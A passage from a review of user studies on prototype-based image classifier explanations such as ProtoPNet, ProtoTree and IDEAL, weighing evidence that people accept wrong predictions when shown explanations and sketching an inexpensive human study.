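People tended to believe predictions that came with an explanation, even when the predictions were wrong. In the first task, participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet, which had a gap of 19.6 points between the first two columns, compared with 5.2 for GradCAM. But they still accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's mistakes. In the second task, people using ProtoPNet's examples did twice as well as guessing, though GradCAM's heat maps helped more. When the classifier's prediction was wrong, people using GradCAM picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype methods on wrong predictions in this task.

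Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, or practically none. They found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either, but their p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so they could have missed even a fairly strong relation.

Participants still liked the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. By the low-risk standard, they would prefer IDEAL with ViT-B to a linear probe on all six of Angelov and colleagues' collections, where IDEAL is at most 3.74 points less accurate. But the same participants had just accepted many wrong predictions, so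 their preference is poor evidence that the explanations work.

Automatic scores can't replace such studies. Kim and colleagues found almost no connection between people's confidence in a prediction and three common measures of how well a heat map covers the object. *HIVE* reports a similar finding from a 2021 study by Nguyen and others, in which people also used explanations to judge whether predictions were correct, and automatic scores were a poor guide to how they performed.

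#### Predictable decisions, unconvincing similarities

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise *HIVE* for covering only two prototype methods on one dataset and for hiding the similarity scores from participants. They also consider people's fine-grained ratings unreliable. In their own experiments, online workers mostly made simple choices. The experiments covered six part-prototype methods, trained on images of birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

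Davoodi's team tested separately whether a prototype marks a clear and relevant part of the object, whether it shows the same thing as the region it matched, and whether people can work out which label the classifier chose. The table gives the percentage of positive answers for the first two tests and of correct answers for the third.

| Method | Clear prototype | Prototype and region show the same thing | People predict the label |
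|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| TesNet | 95.18 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
| SPARROW | 51.79 | 36.74 | 85.40 |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 31.71 | 48.77 |
| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 34.97 | – |

The last two columns correspond closely to the two parts of the objection. People can follow how ProtoPNet gets from its prototypes to a label, but they see the similarity behind a match only about 40% of the time.

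Both figures need some qualification. In the label-prediction task, participants saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a class number and a relative score, so they could do well by adding up the scores for each class without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the classifier's decision. In the similarity task, participants saw two matches at a time and could accept one, both or neither. Some may have chosen only the better of two acceptable matches, which would make the similarity figure too low.

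Davoodi and colleagues give a reason for the weak similarities that also applies to IDEAL. A prototype only has to be closer to the new image than the prototypes of other classes are, so it doesn't have to resemble the image. With one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy even though its prototypes had little in common with the regions they matched. The closest prototype may be only slightly closer than the rest, as in the albatross example.

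Whole-image prototypes would probably do better in a test of visible similarity, because two photographs of Abyssinian cats look alike to almost anyone. But that result would be weak evidence that the prototypes explain the decision, since the photographs would look alike whatever features the backbone responded to.

#### More recent studies

Later work mostly confirms that examples support correct predictions better than they expose wrong ones. *EPIC* (2025) explains existing networks through prototypes. Its participants were confident about correct predictions on ImageNet and CUB but struggled to recognise incorrect ones. In a second test, they saw explanations for the network's two most likely classes and could tell the two apart better than chance. *ProDG* (2026), which generates synthetic prototype pictures, set an easier task. Participants chose between an explanation based on the most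 strongly activated classes and one based on random classes, so even a crude resemblance would have helped them.

*Tell me why* tested whether people could name what a prototype stands for. For each prototype, the study used 50 random pictures in which that prototype had influenced a prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's pictures fitted a single category, such as "breast" or "beak". One prototype responded to text in the pictures, such as a photographer's signature, which is useful to know because the text may be a confounder. But the study did not test whether the prototypes help anyone judge a prediction.

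Examples did help in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tested a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw prototype pictures of the situations behind the program's decisions, and another 25 read only that it had learned from millions of simulations. The group with prototypes anticipated the program's failures better, although it did not report more confidence overall. But the comparison group saw no pictures, so any well-chosen pictures of the track might have helped as much.

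The choice of examples may also matter. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) argues that people who don't know the classes, such as readers faced with an unfamiliar script, need examples typical of a class more than ones merely close to the new image. It also cites earlier research in which examples near the border between two classes were often more informative than the closest ones. That finding is another reason to replace the three most distant prototypes in IDEAL's display with near misses from other classes.

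None of these studies tested IDEAL or xDNN. Angelov and colleagues use selected pictures to support their claim that the methods are interpretable, and report no study with people. Such a study need not cost much. Kim and colleagues spent $70 on one of their studies, which had 50 participants. One group could see a new photograph, the predicted label and the closest prototype, and judge whether the label is right. A second group could do the same task with a random photograph of the predicted class instead of the prototype. If both groups did equally well, people would be learning only what the predicted class looks like, and knowing which stored picture decided the label would not help them.
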